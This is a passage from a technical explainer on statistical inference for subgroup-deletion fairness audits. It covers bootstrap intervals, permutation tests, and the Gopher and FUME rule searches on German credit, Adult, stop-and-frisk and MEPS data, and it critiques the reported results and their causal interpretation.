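The lender's subgroup has a contribution of 0.075/0.20 = 0.375. Both numbers have sampling error, and the errors are related because both numbers are estimated from the same people. An auditor can't just divide 0.029 by 0.20, since that would treat the original gap as exact.

A bootstrap deals with both problems:

1. Draw 160 people from the protected group and 240 from the comparison group, with replacement. Each person brings along both decisions, the one from the original classifier and the one from the retrained classifier.
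2. Calculate both gaps in this resample, and the contribution.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the contributions.

The bootstrap resamples people and keeps the two classifiers' decisions for each person together, which preserves the pairing. It treats both classifiers as fixed, so it requires no retraining. According to *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), statistical inference for fairness audits has developed around fixed models. Because the classifiers are fixed, the interval leaves out retraining noise, which the auditor has to measure by retraining with different random seeds.

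Fieller's interval, a textbook formula for ratios, gives a rough answer without resampling. For the lender's subgroup, it runs from about 0.10 to 0.79. Deleting the subgroup probably reduced the gap, but we can't tell from these data whether the subgroup accounts for a tenth of the gap or most of it. The interval is lopsided because a smaller original gap raises the ratio more than a larger one lowers it.

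If the original gap is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, Fieller's formula gives no finite interval. The true gap might then be zero or close to it, so the contribution, which divides by that gap, could be arbitrarily large. The bootstrap will still produce an interval, but it will depend heavily on a few resamples in which the original gap happened to be tiny or negative. In this case, the auditor should report the change in the gap, with its own interval, rather than the contribution.

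### The German credit data

Much of the published evidence on deletion audits comes from a dataset of 1,000 people. Surve and Pradhan report supports of 5.25% and 7.13% on it, which are 42 and 57 rows out of 800. Pradhan and colleagues report supports of 6.25% and 5.13% for Gopher, which match 50 and 41 rows out of 800. Both teams therefore seem to have trained on 800 people and measured the disparity on the other 200.

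Of these 200, about 82 belong to the protected group, which is 41.1% of the dataset, and 118 to the comparison group. Surve and Pradhan put the gap in favourable predictions at about 10%. If the two rates are 0.65 and 0.75, close to the base rates in the data, the standard error is:

√(0.65 × 0.35/82 + 0.75 × 0.25/118) = 0.066

The gap is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, and its 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.23. If the classifier treated both groups alike, a held-out set of this size would still show an absolute gap of 0.10 or more about 13% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would require about 8,700 held-out people, nearly nine times the size of the whole dataset.

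If the gap in FUME's German Credit results comes from counting decisions, one extra approval in the protected group changes it by 1/82 = 0.012, or 12% of the gap. One fewer approval in the comparison group changes it by more than 8%. The contributions of the five leading subgroups, all between 0.90 and 0.98, therefore differ by less than the effect of a single decision. The contributions also have no finite confidence interval, because the original gap is too close to zero. About one bootstrap resample in 15 would reverse the gap's direction.

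The deletions may nevertheless have had a real effect on the classifier. Closing the gap takes about eight more approvals in the protected group. If eight refusals became approvals and nothing else changed, the gap would fall by 0.098 with a standard error of 0.033, which is hard to attribute to chance. If 16 refusals became approvals and eight approvals became refusals, the same fall would have a standard error of 0.059 and be much less convincing. A table of changed decisions like the lender's would show which happened and be more useful to readers than a percentage with two decimal places.

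Cross-validation is a better design for a dataset this small. The auditor splits the 1,000 people into five parts and trains five times, each time leaving out one part and collecting the decisions on it. Everyone is then a held-out case once. The standard error falls to about 0.03, so a gap of 0.10 would be distinguishable from noise. The auditor has to repeat the five runs for each subgroup, but this is quick with 1,000 rows. Like an average over seeds, the result describes the training procedure rather than one particular classifier.

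### Testing with small groups

The formulas above become unreliable for small groups because they assume the measured rates are close to the true ones. Suppose a held-out set contains three creditworthy members of a group and the classifier approves all of them. The measured true positive rate is 1, and the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/3) = 0, even though three cases are too few to establish that the true rate is 1.

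A permutation test avoids part of the problem. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the group labels among the held-out people thousands of times, recalculating the gap each time. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor calls it significant. DiCiccio and colleagues show that this simple version gives too many false alarms when the groups have different base rates.

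In their simulation, each group had 200 people, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other had the favourable label. The classifier wrongly rejected 10% of the people with this label in each group, so it was fair by this measure. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm 5% of the time, but the simple permutation test gave one 12.2% of the time.

The denominators cause this. The real false negative rates are calculated from about 160 and 40 people, so the gap between them has a standard error of 0.053. Shuffling mixes the groups, leaving about 100 people with the favourable label in each, so the shuffled gaps have a standard error of only 0.042. The test therefore underestimates how large a gap can arise by chance. Dividing each gap, real or shuffled, by its own estimated standard error before comparing them reduced false alarms to 4.9%.

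A basic bootstrap of the same gap gave false alarms 10.8% of the time, and DiCiccio and colleagues recommend their adjusted permutation test instead. The smaller group had 40 relevant people, and the classifier would reject about four of them. Resampling four cases gives little information about how rare such cases are, so bootstrap intervals around contributions may be unreliable too. The lender is in a better position because it has 24 rejected creditworthy applicants in the protected group and 18 in the comparison group.

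Shuffling group labels tests whether a gap exists. To test whether a deletion changed the gap, the auditor can instead randomly choose whether to swap each person's two decisions, as if the original and retrained classifiers were interchangeable. For the lender, swapping affects only the 30 people whose decisions changed. About 1% of the rounds of swapping would produce a change of 0.075 or more in either direction, which agrees with the paired calculation.

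### Borrowing from priors and unlabelled cases

Ji and colleagues start from a Bayesian method that uses only labelled cases. It first treats every value of a group's rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the data. After three approvals out of three, it estimates a rate of 4/5 = 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.16, which is much more sensible than an estimate of 1 with an error of zero. For groups as large as the lender's, the method hardly changes the estimates, and the true positive gap is still 0.175. The intervals were reliable in tests but wide, because the method adds almost no information to the labelled data.

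Their second method gets more information from people whose outcomes are unknown. The classifier gives each of them a score, such as a 70% probability of repaying. If 70% of the people with that score repaid, and other scores were equally accurate, the auditor could count each person scored at 70% as 0.7 of a creditworthy applicant and estimate the true positive rate without labels. Scores are rarely that accurate, so the method uses the labelled cases to fit a correction curve for each group. Each curve has only three parameters, and the method assumes that the groups' curves are related, so data from a large group can help fit the curve for a small one.

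With 200 labelled cases from the Adult data, ordinary estimates of a neural network's gap in true positive rate between men and women were off by 16.3 percentage points on average, likely because only about seven of the 200 would be high-earning women. The Bayesian method was off by 14.3 points without unlabelled data and by 4.3 with it. For the gap between men and women in predicting violent reoffending in the COMPAS data, the average error fell from 14.9 points to 2.9.

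On the German data, the average error of the age gap for a logistic regression fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. The comparison makes every method look more accurate than it is, because Ji and colleagues took the gap in all 334 of their test cases as the truth. The gap in a sample of 200 of those cases will be about 37% closer to that figure, on average, than to the gap in the population the cases came from. For the gap between men and women in the neural network's true positive rates, the estimate with unlabelled data was worse than the ordinary one, with an error of 1.6 points compared with 0.7.

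If the correction curve has the wrong shape, the estimated gap can be biased, and more unlabelled data will not fix that. Ji and colleagues prove only that the error in the gap can't exceed the sum of the two groups' average calibration errors. Their intervals also became overconfident as the number of labelled cases grew. The method assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, which is doubtful for a lender whose unlabelled cases are mostly people it refused. A curve fitted to approved borrowers may be too generous to refused applicants.

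In a deletion audit, the original and retrained classifiers would give the same applicant different scores, and using a separate correction curve for each could create a spurious difference between them. Whether an applicant would repay doesn't depend on the classifier, so it would be better to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying once and use it for both.

*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* describes a related method by Gao and Gronsbell, which also combines labelled and unlabelled audit data and fills in the missing outcomes with calibrated predictions. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) prefers ordinary confidence intervals to Bayesian models for groups such as older Black women. It argues that the models don't permit the same kind of statistical analysis, though they may give more accurate estimates. This is a fair objection if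 an auditor has to defend a finding to a regulator, but accuracy matters more if the auditor wants the best guess about where to look next.

### Bounds for many held-out groups at once

An auditor may also want to know which groups a deletion helped or harmed, beyond the two in the headline gap. Checking dozens of held-out groups one at a time would turn up some large differences by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap to produce bounds that hold for all the groups at once. The method needs only the model's predictions on held-out data.

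They applied it to 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, in 58 groups defined by combinations of race, gender and age. It flagged groups whose false positive rate exceeded the average by more than five percentage points, while limiting the expected share of false flags to 10%. They use a stricter standard to certify that a group is treated adequately, because a false assurance does more harm than a false alarm. Under that standard, all the bounds are correct together 95% of the time.

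The smallest groups are again the difficulty, because their rates vary so much that they would determine the width of every group's bounds. Cherian and Candès therefore give small groups less weight in the bootstrap. In the version they recommend, a bound's width is proportional to one over the square root of the group's size, as usual, for groups above a threshold such as 1% of the data. Below the threshold, the width grows much faster as groups get smaller. With a 1% threshold, the bound for a group with 0.5% of the data is 2.8 times as wide as the usual rule would make it, and for a group with 0.1% it is about 32 times as wide, which makes it worthless. The guarantees are also exact only for large samples.

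One percent of the lender's 400 applicants is four people, so the threshold would have to be much higher. The method accepts nearly any score for each person, so an auditor could use the one from the paired calculation, which is 1 for a new approval, −1 for a new refusal and 0 otherwise. The bounds would then apply to the change in each group's approval rate. With 10,000 unlabelled applications, the lender could check whether a deletion that narrowed the gap between the two main groups had also led to a much lower approval rate for, say, young applicants without savings.

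## How are responsible subgroups found, and what have the searches turned up?

The lender's 5% subgroup was given in advance, but an auditor usually has to find one, and even a small table allows a great many rules for defining subgroups. FUME describes the 1,000 people in the German credit data with 69 conditions, such as "rents" or "savings between 100 and 500 marks". There are more than 860,000 ways to choose four of them. Some of these combinations are contradictory, but testing the rest would still take far too long, even with unlearning.

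Gopher and FUME both adapt frequent-itemset mining, a technique that database researchers developed to find products that shoppers often buy together.

### Growing rules one condition at a time

The search starts with single conditions and combines them. To make a rule with three conditions, the program merges two two-condition rules that share a condition. For example, "female and rents" and "female and aged 45 or over" become "female, rents and aged 45 or over". Both programs discard rules that contradict themselves, such as "under 50 and over 70".

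The program drops any rule whose support is below a minimum, which was 5% in Gopher's main experiments. It can also skip every longer version of that rule, because adding a condition never adds rows. If 4% of borrowers have a guarantor, then at most 4% both have a guarantor and rent their homes. The same property makes itemset mining fast, for example when searching for products that shoppers often buy together.

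The other pruning rules depend on the disparity:

- Gopher keeps a merged rule only if its estimated responsibility is higher than that of both rules it came from. Pradhan and colleagues reason that longer rules are harder to read, so an extra condition should bring a larger effect.
- FUME also drops a merged rule that contributes less than either of its parents, as well as any rule whose deletion doesn't reduce the disparity.
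- FUME limits the number of conditions and sets a maximum support. It doesn't report rules above the maximum, but it goes on merging them, because their longer versions may fall within the range.

On the German data, the number of candidates in Gopher's search rose from 29 with one condition to 62,955 with six, and the search time from 0.03 seconds to about 25 minutes.

On the same data, FUME explored 59 of the 69 single conditions, 1,322 of the 2,346 possible pairs, 502 rules with three conditions and 416 with four, for a total of 2,299. Surve and Pradhan report that pruning removed 99.94% of the 873,181 possible rules at level three. That total is too high because it counts every way to pair the 1,322 surviving two-condition rules, and most of those pairs share no condition and can't merge. Only 52,394 sets of three conditions exist, so pruning removed about 99% of them.

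### Why disparity breaks the guarantee

Adding conditions to a rule can't increase its support, but it can raise or lower its contribution. Suppose some of the lender's borrowers have high savings and rent their homes. Deleting those in the comparison group would lower the gap by 0.03, and deleting those in the protected group would raise it by 0.03. Deleting all of them might leave the gap at 0.20, so FUME would drop the rule "high savings and rents". But adding "in the comparison group" gives a rule with a contribution of 0.15. FUME can still find this longer rule by merging two other pairs of conditions, if it keeps both pairs.

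Surve and Pradhan acknowledge that fairness measures aren't additive and that comparing a rule with its parent rules is a heuristic. FUME may therefore miss the best rule without any sign of it. It reduces this risk by considering every pair of conditions before it prunes by contribution, so this pruning can only make it miss rules with three or more conditions.

Gopher has a further problem, because it ranks rules by contribution divided by support but prunes them by contribution alone. Take the lender's 20% subgroup, which has a contribution of 0.6 and a score of 3. Suppose that adding a condition cuts its support to 6% and its contribution to 0.5. The shorter list of people now scores 8.3, which would put it ahead of the 5% subgroup with its 7.5. Gopher would discard it, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. (The paper's pseudocode works this way, although its worked illustration compares scores,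 which would keep the rule.)

In the preprint version of FUME, *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2024), the auditor can avoid this by choosing to compare a rule with its parents on the fall in disparity per deleted row.

### Filtering out near-duplicates

Many of the surviving rules pick out nearly the same people. Gopher measures the overlap with a containment score, the share of one rule's rows that another rule also covers. It goes down the ranked list and skips any rule whose containment in an already chosen rule exceeds a set limit. This filter took less than a tenth of a second in every German search.

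Containment depends on which subgroup comes first. If a 5% subgroup is already on the list, a 20% subgroup that includes all of it has a containment of 0.25 and will probably stay. If the 20% subgroup comes first, the 5% subgroup has a containment of 1 and drops out. Dividing by support tends to put small subgroups first, so a broad subgroup can appear below a narrow one that it contains.

Surve and Pradhan describe no such filter for FUME, and its results contain near-duplicates.

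### What Gopher found

For each of three datasets, Pradhan and colleagues list three rules that describe training subgroups. They measure disparity as the statistical parity gap by age in the German data, by sex in the Adult census data and by race in the New York stop-and-frisk data. They retrained the model without each subgroup to measure how much the disparity fell.

| Data and model | Rule | Support | Fall in disparity |
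|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | Aged 45 or over, female | 5.00% | 55.2% |
| | Aged 45 or over, male, paid back all credits duly | 6.25% | 35.8% |
| | No other debtors, 1 to 4 years in job, instalment rate 4%, 2 years at address | 5.13% | 14.8% |
| Adult, neural network | Male, bachelor's degree, private sector | 7.89% | 12.0% |
| | Female, divorced or separated, aged 45 or over | 6.27% | 11.0% |
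| | Female, some college, not a husband or wife | 7.39% | 6.0% |
| Stop-and-frisk, logistic regression | Black, fits no relevant description, outside, under 25 | 16.89% | 25.6% |
| | Black, fits no relevant description, outside, 25 to 45 | 12.95% | 13.7% |
| | White, no violent crime, casing a victim, not near the scene of an offence | 7.04% | 8.2% |

The first German rule is the strongest result, since 5% of the rows account for more than half of the gap. Pradhan and colleagues found that the rows behind the top German rules are mostly older people labelled as good risks, so deleting them weakens the link between age and a good label. The stop-and-frisk rules are much less selective. Deleting the 13% of rows covered by the second one removes 14% of the gap, about what its size would suggest.

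A simpler method sometimes scored higher than Gopher by Gopher's standard. Pradhan and colleagues estimated each training row's first-order influence, trained a decision tree to predict those estimates, and read rules off the tree's branches. On the stop-and-frisk data, deleting the 13.2% of rows covered by the tree's best rule removed 27% of the gap, for a score of 2.0, compared with 1.5 for Gopher's best rule. On Adult, one of the tree's rules covered 5.9% of the rows and removed 11% of the gap, which also beats all three of Gopher's rules. Gopher may have ranked these rules too low because of errors in its estimates, or it may have pruned them.

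The tree method was unstable on the German data, though. When the team fitted the logistic regression with PyTorch, the tree split first on age and its top two rules agreed with Gopher's. With scikit-learn, another software library, the tree split first on the instalment rate and gave entirely different rules. The two libraries probably differed in details such as the penalty on large weights or when training stopped.

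These datasets have no list of faulty rows to check a search against. In a separate test, Pradhan and colleagues planted poisoned rows designed to make a model less accurate or less fair. They then clustered the training data and ranked the clusters by estimated influence. The top two clusters contained almost 70% of the planted rows, while a standard outlier detector found none. This supports the influence estimates but doesn't test the search through rules, because a clustering program chose the groups.

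### What FUME found

The model in every FUME experiment is a DaRE random forest, and each rule below covers 5% to 15% of the rows. The disparity is again the statistical parity gap, measured by race for the MEPS medical survey and by sex for the California census data. Surve and Pradhan list five rules for each dataset, and the table shows all five for the German data and the top three for the others.

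| Data and model | Rule | Support | Fall in disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, forest | Checking account below 0 marks, high number of dependants | 5.00% | 97.79% |
| | Savings of 100 to 500 marks, skilled employee | 7.13% | 95.58% |
| | Instalment plan with a bank, no other debtors | 12.00% | 93.38% |
| | No checking account, no known property | 5.25% | 91.17% |
| | Rents, female and divorced, separated or married | 10.00% | 89.91% |
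| Adult, forest | Male, bachelor's degree | 11.67% | 51.89% |
| | Works in sales, middle-aged | 6.54% | 36.43% |
| | Clerical worker | 12.33% | 35.53% |
| Stop-and-frisk, forest | Female | 6.51% | 100% |
| | Light weight, not casing a victim | 6.44% | 39.95% |
| | Heavy build, fits no relevant description | 6.87% | 35.99% |
| California census, forest | Works overtime, private sector | 14.74% | 27.32% |
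| | Senior | 10.41% | 20.30% |
| | Middle-aged, some college but no degree | 9.59% | 15.01% |
| MEPS, forest | Cancer diagnosis, no chronic bronchitis | 5.86% | 80.75% |
| | Has health insurance, unemployed | 10.73% | 76.01% |
| | Cancer diagnosis, no emphysema | 5.81% | 74.34% |

Four of the five MEPS rules are about cancer. Deleting everyone who matches "cancer diagnosis" alone, 6.17% of the rows, removes 71.49% of the gap. Adding "no chronic bronchitis" to the rule leaves 0.31% of the rows, about 30 people, in the training data, yet the gap shrinks by a further nine percentage points. Those 30 people may have that large an effect, but chance variation between forests is at least as likely an explanation.

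In their 2024 preprint, Surve and Pradhan report that deleting women from the stop-and-frisk training data removed exactly 100% of the disparity by statistical parity, predictive parity and equalized odds, which is hard to believe. The base rates of the two racial groups differ (38% and 30%), so all three gaps can reach zero only if the forest stops making correct positive predictions, for example by predicting the negative outcome for everyone. That doesn't fit the reported rise in the importance of several other features, so the calculation may be wrong.

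The preprint also lists rules for the other two measures, predictive parity and equalized odds. On the German data, the best rule removed 25% of the predictive parity gap, and five different rules each removed exactly 100% of the equalized odds gap. That is surprising in a small held-out set, where the two groups' rates have different denominators. On Adult, no rule removed more than 2.3% of the predictive parity gap, but deleting married people in managerial jobs removed 96% of the equalized odds gap.

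Accuracy changed little in these tests, and sometimes rose. For most of the German rules, the change is a multiple of 0.68%, or one decision out of 146, so the forest seems to have classified 146 of 200 held-out people correctly. Deleting the top rule led to five fewer correct decisions, and deleting the fourth did not change the number.

Surve and Pradhan also report results for FUME's baseline, which deletes the protected group's unfavourable cases, on four of the datasets.

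| Data | Protected group's share of the data | Rows deleted | Effect on disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 41.10% | 14.75% | Fell by 85.5% |
| Adult | 32.50% | 40.34% | Fell by 74.4% |
| Stop-and-frisk | 35.94% | 44.8% | Eight times as large, in the other direction |
| MEPS | 64.07% | 55.8% | Fell by 72.2% |

On the German and MEPS data, FUME's best rule removed more of the gap than the baseline did, with far fewer rows. The other two results can't be right as described. The baseline deletes only part of the protected group, yet it removed 40.34% of the Adult data, where the whole group makes up 32.50%. In the stop-and-frisk data, the program may have treated the larger group as the protected one, since the unfavourable cases would then come to roughly 44.8%.

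### Two answers for the German data

Gopher and FUME found no rules in common on the German data. Gopher's top two rules both include age, the trait that defines the groups, while none of FUME's five rules do.

Gopher and FUME differ most obviously in the models they explain: Gopher explains a logistic regression, which gives each feature one weight, and FUME explains a forest, which can treat young and old renters quite differently. They also estimate effects differently and use different conditions to describe people. Only 29 single conditions passed Gopher's support threshold, while FUME explored 59.

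The ranking formula explains less than one might expect. FUME's top rule has the minimum support of 5% and a contribution of 0.98, so it would score 19.6 under Gopher's formula, compared with 11.0 for Gopher's best.

The two systems may be explaining different gaps. Both papers divide the age groups at 45, but Surve and Pradhan count 58.9% of the people as older. In Gopher's table, women aged 45 or over are only 5% of the rows. Judging by one of the preprint's rules, women are at least 14% of the data, so at most about a third of them could be that old. The figures would fit together more easily if FUME had used a lower boundary.

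FUME and Gopher agree more closely on the Adult data, which are 45 times larger. FUME's top rule is men with a bachelor's degree, and Gopher's is men with a bachelor's degree who work in the private sector. The rules' contributions differ widely, at 0.52 and 0.12, but the systems found overlapping groups using different models and searches.

### Deleting newspaper articles

Brunet and colleagues searched for sources of bias in text. The subgroups they looked for are sets of documents, with no rule describing which documents belong. They used GloVe, a model that gives each word a vector (a list of numbers) based on how often other words appear near it. Words that appear near similar words get similar vectors.

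The Word Embedding Association Test measures bias in word vectors. Its gender version uses eight science words, eight arts words, eight male words and eight female words. For each science or arts word, it takes the average similarity to the male words minus the average similarity to the female words. The bias is the average of these differences for the science words minus their average for the arts words, divided by their standard deviation across all 16 words. It was 1.14 for vectors trained on 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007.

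Retraining without each article was impractical, so they used an influence function. The full Hessian would have been far too large, so they treated all of GloVe's parameters except the word vectors as fixed, which let them calculate the change in each word's vector separately. For each article, they then had to update only the vectors of the test words that appeared in it.

The check by retraining went as follows:

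1. Train ten sets of vectors with different random seeds, estimate each article's effect with each set, and average the estimates.
2. Collect the articles with the largest estimated effects in either direction, in batches of 100 to 10,000. (For a second corpus, Simple English Wikipedia, the batches had 10 to 1,000 articles.)
3. Draw random batches for comparison.
4. Delete each batch, train five new sets of vectors with different seeds, and measure the bias again.

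They tested batches of articles because the effect of a single article is too small to detect. The bias varied by about 11% of its value between random seeds, while they estimated that the most influential article accounted for roughly half a percent.

The estimated and measured biases agreed closely, with a squared correlation of at least 0.985 in all four combinations of corpus and test. (The second test compared musical instruments and weapons.) The batches shifted the bias in both directions and varied a hundredfold in size, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, and the estimates were too small when the bias reversed. Selecting batches by estimated effect still clearly worked, since 38 of the 40 chosen this way changed the bias significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random batches, about the number expected from a 5% false alarm rate.

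Deleting 1,000 New York Times articles, 0.07% of the total, reversed the gender bias. Brunet and colleagues used GloVe to find the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, and deleting them lowered the bias of word2vec, a different algorithm, from 1.35 to 0.11. On Wikipedia, deleting the ten articles chosen using the influence function reduced the bias by 40%, compared with 4% for ten chosen by a simpler search based only on counts of neighbouring words.

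Most of the articles' titles fit their effect on the bias. An obituary of a male astronomer was among those that increased it, and "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" was among those that reduced it. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists. A few articles can greatly change a rare word's vector, and each word is one eighth of its list. The 0.07% result is therefore partly due to a fragile measure, much as a true positive rate is fragile when it is calculated from only a few people.

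### The best of a thousand

Deleting the lender's 5% subgroup lowered the approval gap by 0.075, with a standard error of 0.029 from the choice of held-out applicants. The reduction is 2.6 standard errors from zero, which is good evidence if the auditor chose this subgroup in advance but poor evidence if it ranked first in a long search.

Suppose the lender tests 1,000 unrelated subgroups, none of which affects the gap among applicants in general. By chance, deleting each one will still appear to change the gap slightly among the 400 held-out applicants. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best subgroup would appear to lower the gap by about 3.24 × 0.029 = 0.094. That is more than the 0.075 the lender observed. About five of the 1,000 subgroups would appear to lower the gap by at least 0.075.

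| Subgroups tested, none with an effect | Apparent fall from the best one | Apparent contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.073 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.094 | 0.47 |
| 62,955 | 0.124 | 0.62 |

The calculation assumes the subgroups' results are independent, but rules overlap, and deleting overlapping subgroups tends to have similar effects. Searching 1,000 related rules is more like searching a smaller number of unrelated ones, though it is hard to say how many. The calculation also assumes normally distributed errors, which is only roughly true when each result depends on about 30 changed decisions.

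Most importantly, it assumes that every deletion has a standard error of 0.029, which would be true if each changed about as many decisions as the lender's did. A deletion that changes only eight decisions has a standard error of about 0.014, and the best of 1,000 such deletions would appear to lower the gap by about 0.046. Retraining noise would increase the standard errors and make the problem worse.

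Searching also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the true effects of the 1,000 subgroups vary with a standard deviation of 0.013, as in the earlier example of retraining noise. Sampling error raises the standard deviation of the measured effects to 0.032. The best subgroup would show a fall of about 0.10, but its true effect would average only about 0.017.

The same reasoning gives a rough check on FUME's results. The table assumes that Surve and Pradhan held out a fifth of each dataset, that a typical deletion changes 5% of the decisions, and that the forest's gap equals the gap between the groups' labels.

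| Data | Gap | Best of 1,000 by luck | FUME's best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MEPS | 0.13 | 0.032 | 0.11 |
| Adult | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0.10 |
| Stop-and-frisk (second rule) | 0.08 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| California census | 0.12 | 0.009 | 0.034 |

The German result is the only one that chance could explain. If none of FUME's 1,322 pairs of conditions had any effect, about three would still appear to remove at least 90% of the German gap, and FUME found four. The four may still have real effects, but an auditor with only these figures would have no reason to think so. In the larger datasets, the best rules have effects well beyond what sampling luck would produce, although chance may still have affected the order within each list.

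### Confirming what a search finds

One remedy is for the auditor to find the best rules on one set of held-out people and measure their effects on a confirmation set, a second group that the search never uses. Any luck that put a subgroup first in the search does not carry over to the confirmation set, so the new result is an ordinary estimate with an ordinary standard error. Testing only the top two or three rules keeps the number of comparisons small.

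But this leaves the auditor with fewer people for each step. If the lender splits its 400 applicants in half, the standard error for each half rises to 0.041, and a true effect of 0.075 would typically be only 1.8 standard errors from zero. For the approval gap, though, the lender could search with the 400 and confirm with its 10,000 unlabelled applications, where the standard error would be about 0.006.

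With only 1,000 rows, an auditor can use cross-validation to measure a rule's effect on data that the search didn't use, provided that the auditor repeats the whole search, not just the training, each time a part is left out. The repeats also show whether the search keeps finding the same rule, and if it finds a different one each time, none of them deserves much trust.

Using new random seeds does not replace testing on new people, because if the same 400 applicants happen to favour a subgroup, they will favour it with every seed.

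The other remedy compares the best rule with the best of the same number of random deletions. For 1,000 rules, the auditor draws 1,000 random sets of rows with matching sizes, deletes each in turn, and records the largest fall in unfairness. The auditor does this 19 times. If the rules were no better than random deletions, the best rule would beat all 19 records about one time in 20.

To allow for overlap, the auditor can shuffle the row numbers and apply the rules to the shuffled list. This produces random sets with the same sizes and overlaps as the real subgroups. However, deleting random rows may change fewer decisions than deleting similar people, which would make the comparison too lenient. Random sets with the same mix of groups and labels as the real subgroups are a fairer match.

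The running time depends on the search method. Gopher took 1.59 seconds to search the German data for rules with up to three conditions, so 19 more rounds would take half a minute. FUME took 131 seconds on the same data, so 19 more rounds would take about 40 minutes, and almost two days on the California data.

Pradhan and colleagues describe neither remedy. They split each dataset into training and test data, and use the test data to define the disparity that Gopher is meant to explain. Retraining without the top subgroups corrects errors in the estimates, but the disparity is still measured on the same test data that helped put those subgroups at the top.

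FUME also lacks a comparison with random deletions. Surve and Pradhan used random subsets of the German data only to compare unlearning with retraining, but their plots for predictive parity give some idea of what such a comparison would have found. If the axes show contributions, as the paper labels them, random deletions contributed up to about 0.20, while the preprint's five best rules for predictive parity contributed between 0.19 and 0.25. At least two of the five would then be no better than the best random subsets. In what appear to be the same plots, the preprint says the axes show the model's fairness after the deletion. On that reading, random deletions left predictive parity gaps from 0.08 to 0.20, and a 25% reduction in the original gap would leave a gap well within that range.

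Brunet and colleagues came closest to a proper check. They retrained with new seeds and compared their chosen batches with random ones, although for the New York Times they had only six random batches, each of 10,000 articles. They didn't compare against the best of many random batches, but none of the random batches they tried came close to reversing the bias. Their test on word2vec also partly confirms the result, because the search never used that algorithm. However, they chose the articles by their effect on one set of test words and measured the result with the same set, so the reversal may be smaller for other science and gender words.

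## Is a subgroup with a large contribution the cause, and should it be removed?

Suppose the lender has confirmed that deleting the 5% subgroup lowers the approval gap from 0.20 to 0.125 across repeated random seeds. The gap also falls among applicants the search never used, and random deletions of the same size reduce it much less. The lender still has to work out what those rows did and what to do about them.

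### In what sense the rows are a cause

The result is causal, not just a correlation, because the auditor removes some rows, say 50, from one training set and retrains with everything else the same. Pradhan and colleagues use the term "causal responsibility" because of this intervention. Comparing lenders that happen to have different records wouldn't isolate the effect of those records, since the lenders might also differ in their customers or their software.

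The lender can therefore say that including these rows raised this classifier's approval gap by 0.075. It can't say much more, because other rows might matter more under another algorithm or fairness measure, and near-copies left in the training data could have kept the gap unchanged after the deletion.

Deleting a subgroup changes the training data but not the events it records. Suppose one branch charged older women higher interest, and more of them defaulted as a result. Deleting their rows shows how the classifier would behave if it had never seen these women. It doesn't show how the classifier would behave if the branch had charged them the normal rate, because their rows would then still be in the data, with fewer defaults. The lender would need a model of how interest rates affect repayment to answer that question. Yao and Liu come closer, since their method changes training rows instead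 of removing them, but they state that their work is not causal inference. They use "counterfactual" only in its everyday sense, because it is often unclear whether the data could identify the true counterfactuals.

A large contribution also doesn't show that the rows are wrong or discriminatory. Deleting accurate rows can narrow a gap too, as with the simplified lender based on the work of Pfohl and colleagues.

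Evidence of a fault has to come from outside the audit. If the lender has 1,000 training rows, the subgroup is 50 files, which a loan officer could read in a few days. The officer should also read 50 randomly chosen files, preferably without knowing which files are from the subgroup. Finding six wrong labels in the subgroup means little if the random files also contain six.

### Married couples in the census data

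Such outside evidence exists for the Adult census data. The income column gives household income for married people, so a married man's label can reflect his wife's earnings as well as his own. Deleting all the married people removes almost the whole gap between men and women. This result agrees with a known fault in the data and a plausible mechanism, and auditors rarely have stronger evidence.

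Even here, deletion would be a poor remedy, because the classifier would be trained without any married people and then applied to a population in which almost half the people are married. Only the married people's income figures are unsuitable, so the right repair is to keep these people in the data and replace household income with each person's own income, which would require going back to the original survey.

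The size of a contribution is also a poor guide to where a problem lies. When Pradhan and colleagues ran Gopher on a neural network trained on these data, its first rule described men with a bachelor's degree who worked in the private sector. Many of these men are probably married, so the rule may partly pick up the household-income fault, but an investigator who looked for errors in their education records would find none.

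### Women in the stop-and-frisk data

The stop-and-frisk result is much harder to interpret. When Surve and Pradhan deleted the women, who made up 6.51% of the training data, the whole racial gap in the forest's predictions disappeared. They argue that sex is highly correlated with race in these records, so a forest that can no longer rely on sex also relies less on race.

Part of this explanation is certainly right. Once every training row describes a man, no tree can use sex to separate people, and the measured importance of the feature "male" fell by 100%. But the forest then gives each woman the same prediction as a man with the same other features. If women made up 6.5% of each racial group, this would probably move both groups' rates in the same direction, and by at most 6.5 percentage points. That isn't enough to close a gap of about eight points, the size of the gap in the labels.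 For the explanation to hold, one racial group must contain a far larger share of women than the other, or the predictions for men must have changed too.

The predictions for men may well have changed. The importance of "actions indicative of a drug transaction" as a reason for the stop rose by 116%, and that of "acting as a lookout" rose by 119%. Surve and Pradhan don't explain why removing women would make a forest rely more on these reasons in its predictions for men. The increases could be a real effect, a chance difference between two forests, or an error in the calculation.

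To help decide, the auditor could calculate the racial gap separately for men and women, before and after the deletion. Removing the sex column but keeping the women's rows would directly test the correlation explanation. Counting the positive predictions would show whether the new forest had started giving everyone the same answer.

Even if the effect remained after all this, it wouldn't mean that the records of women were faulty, or that the women, who were 6.5% of the people stopped, were to blame for how the police treated the rest.

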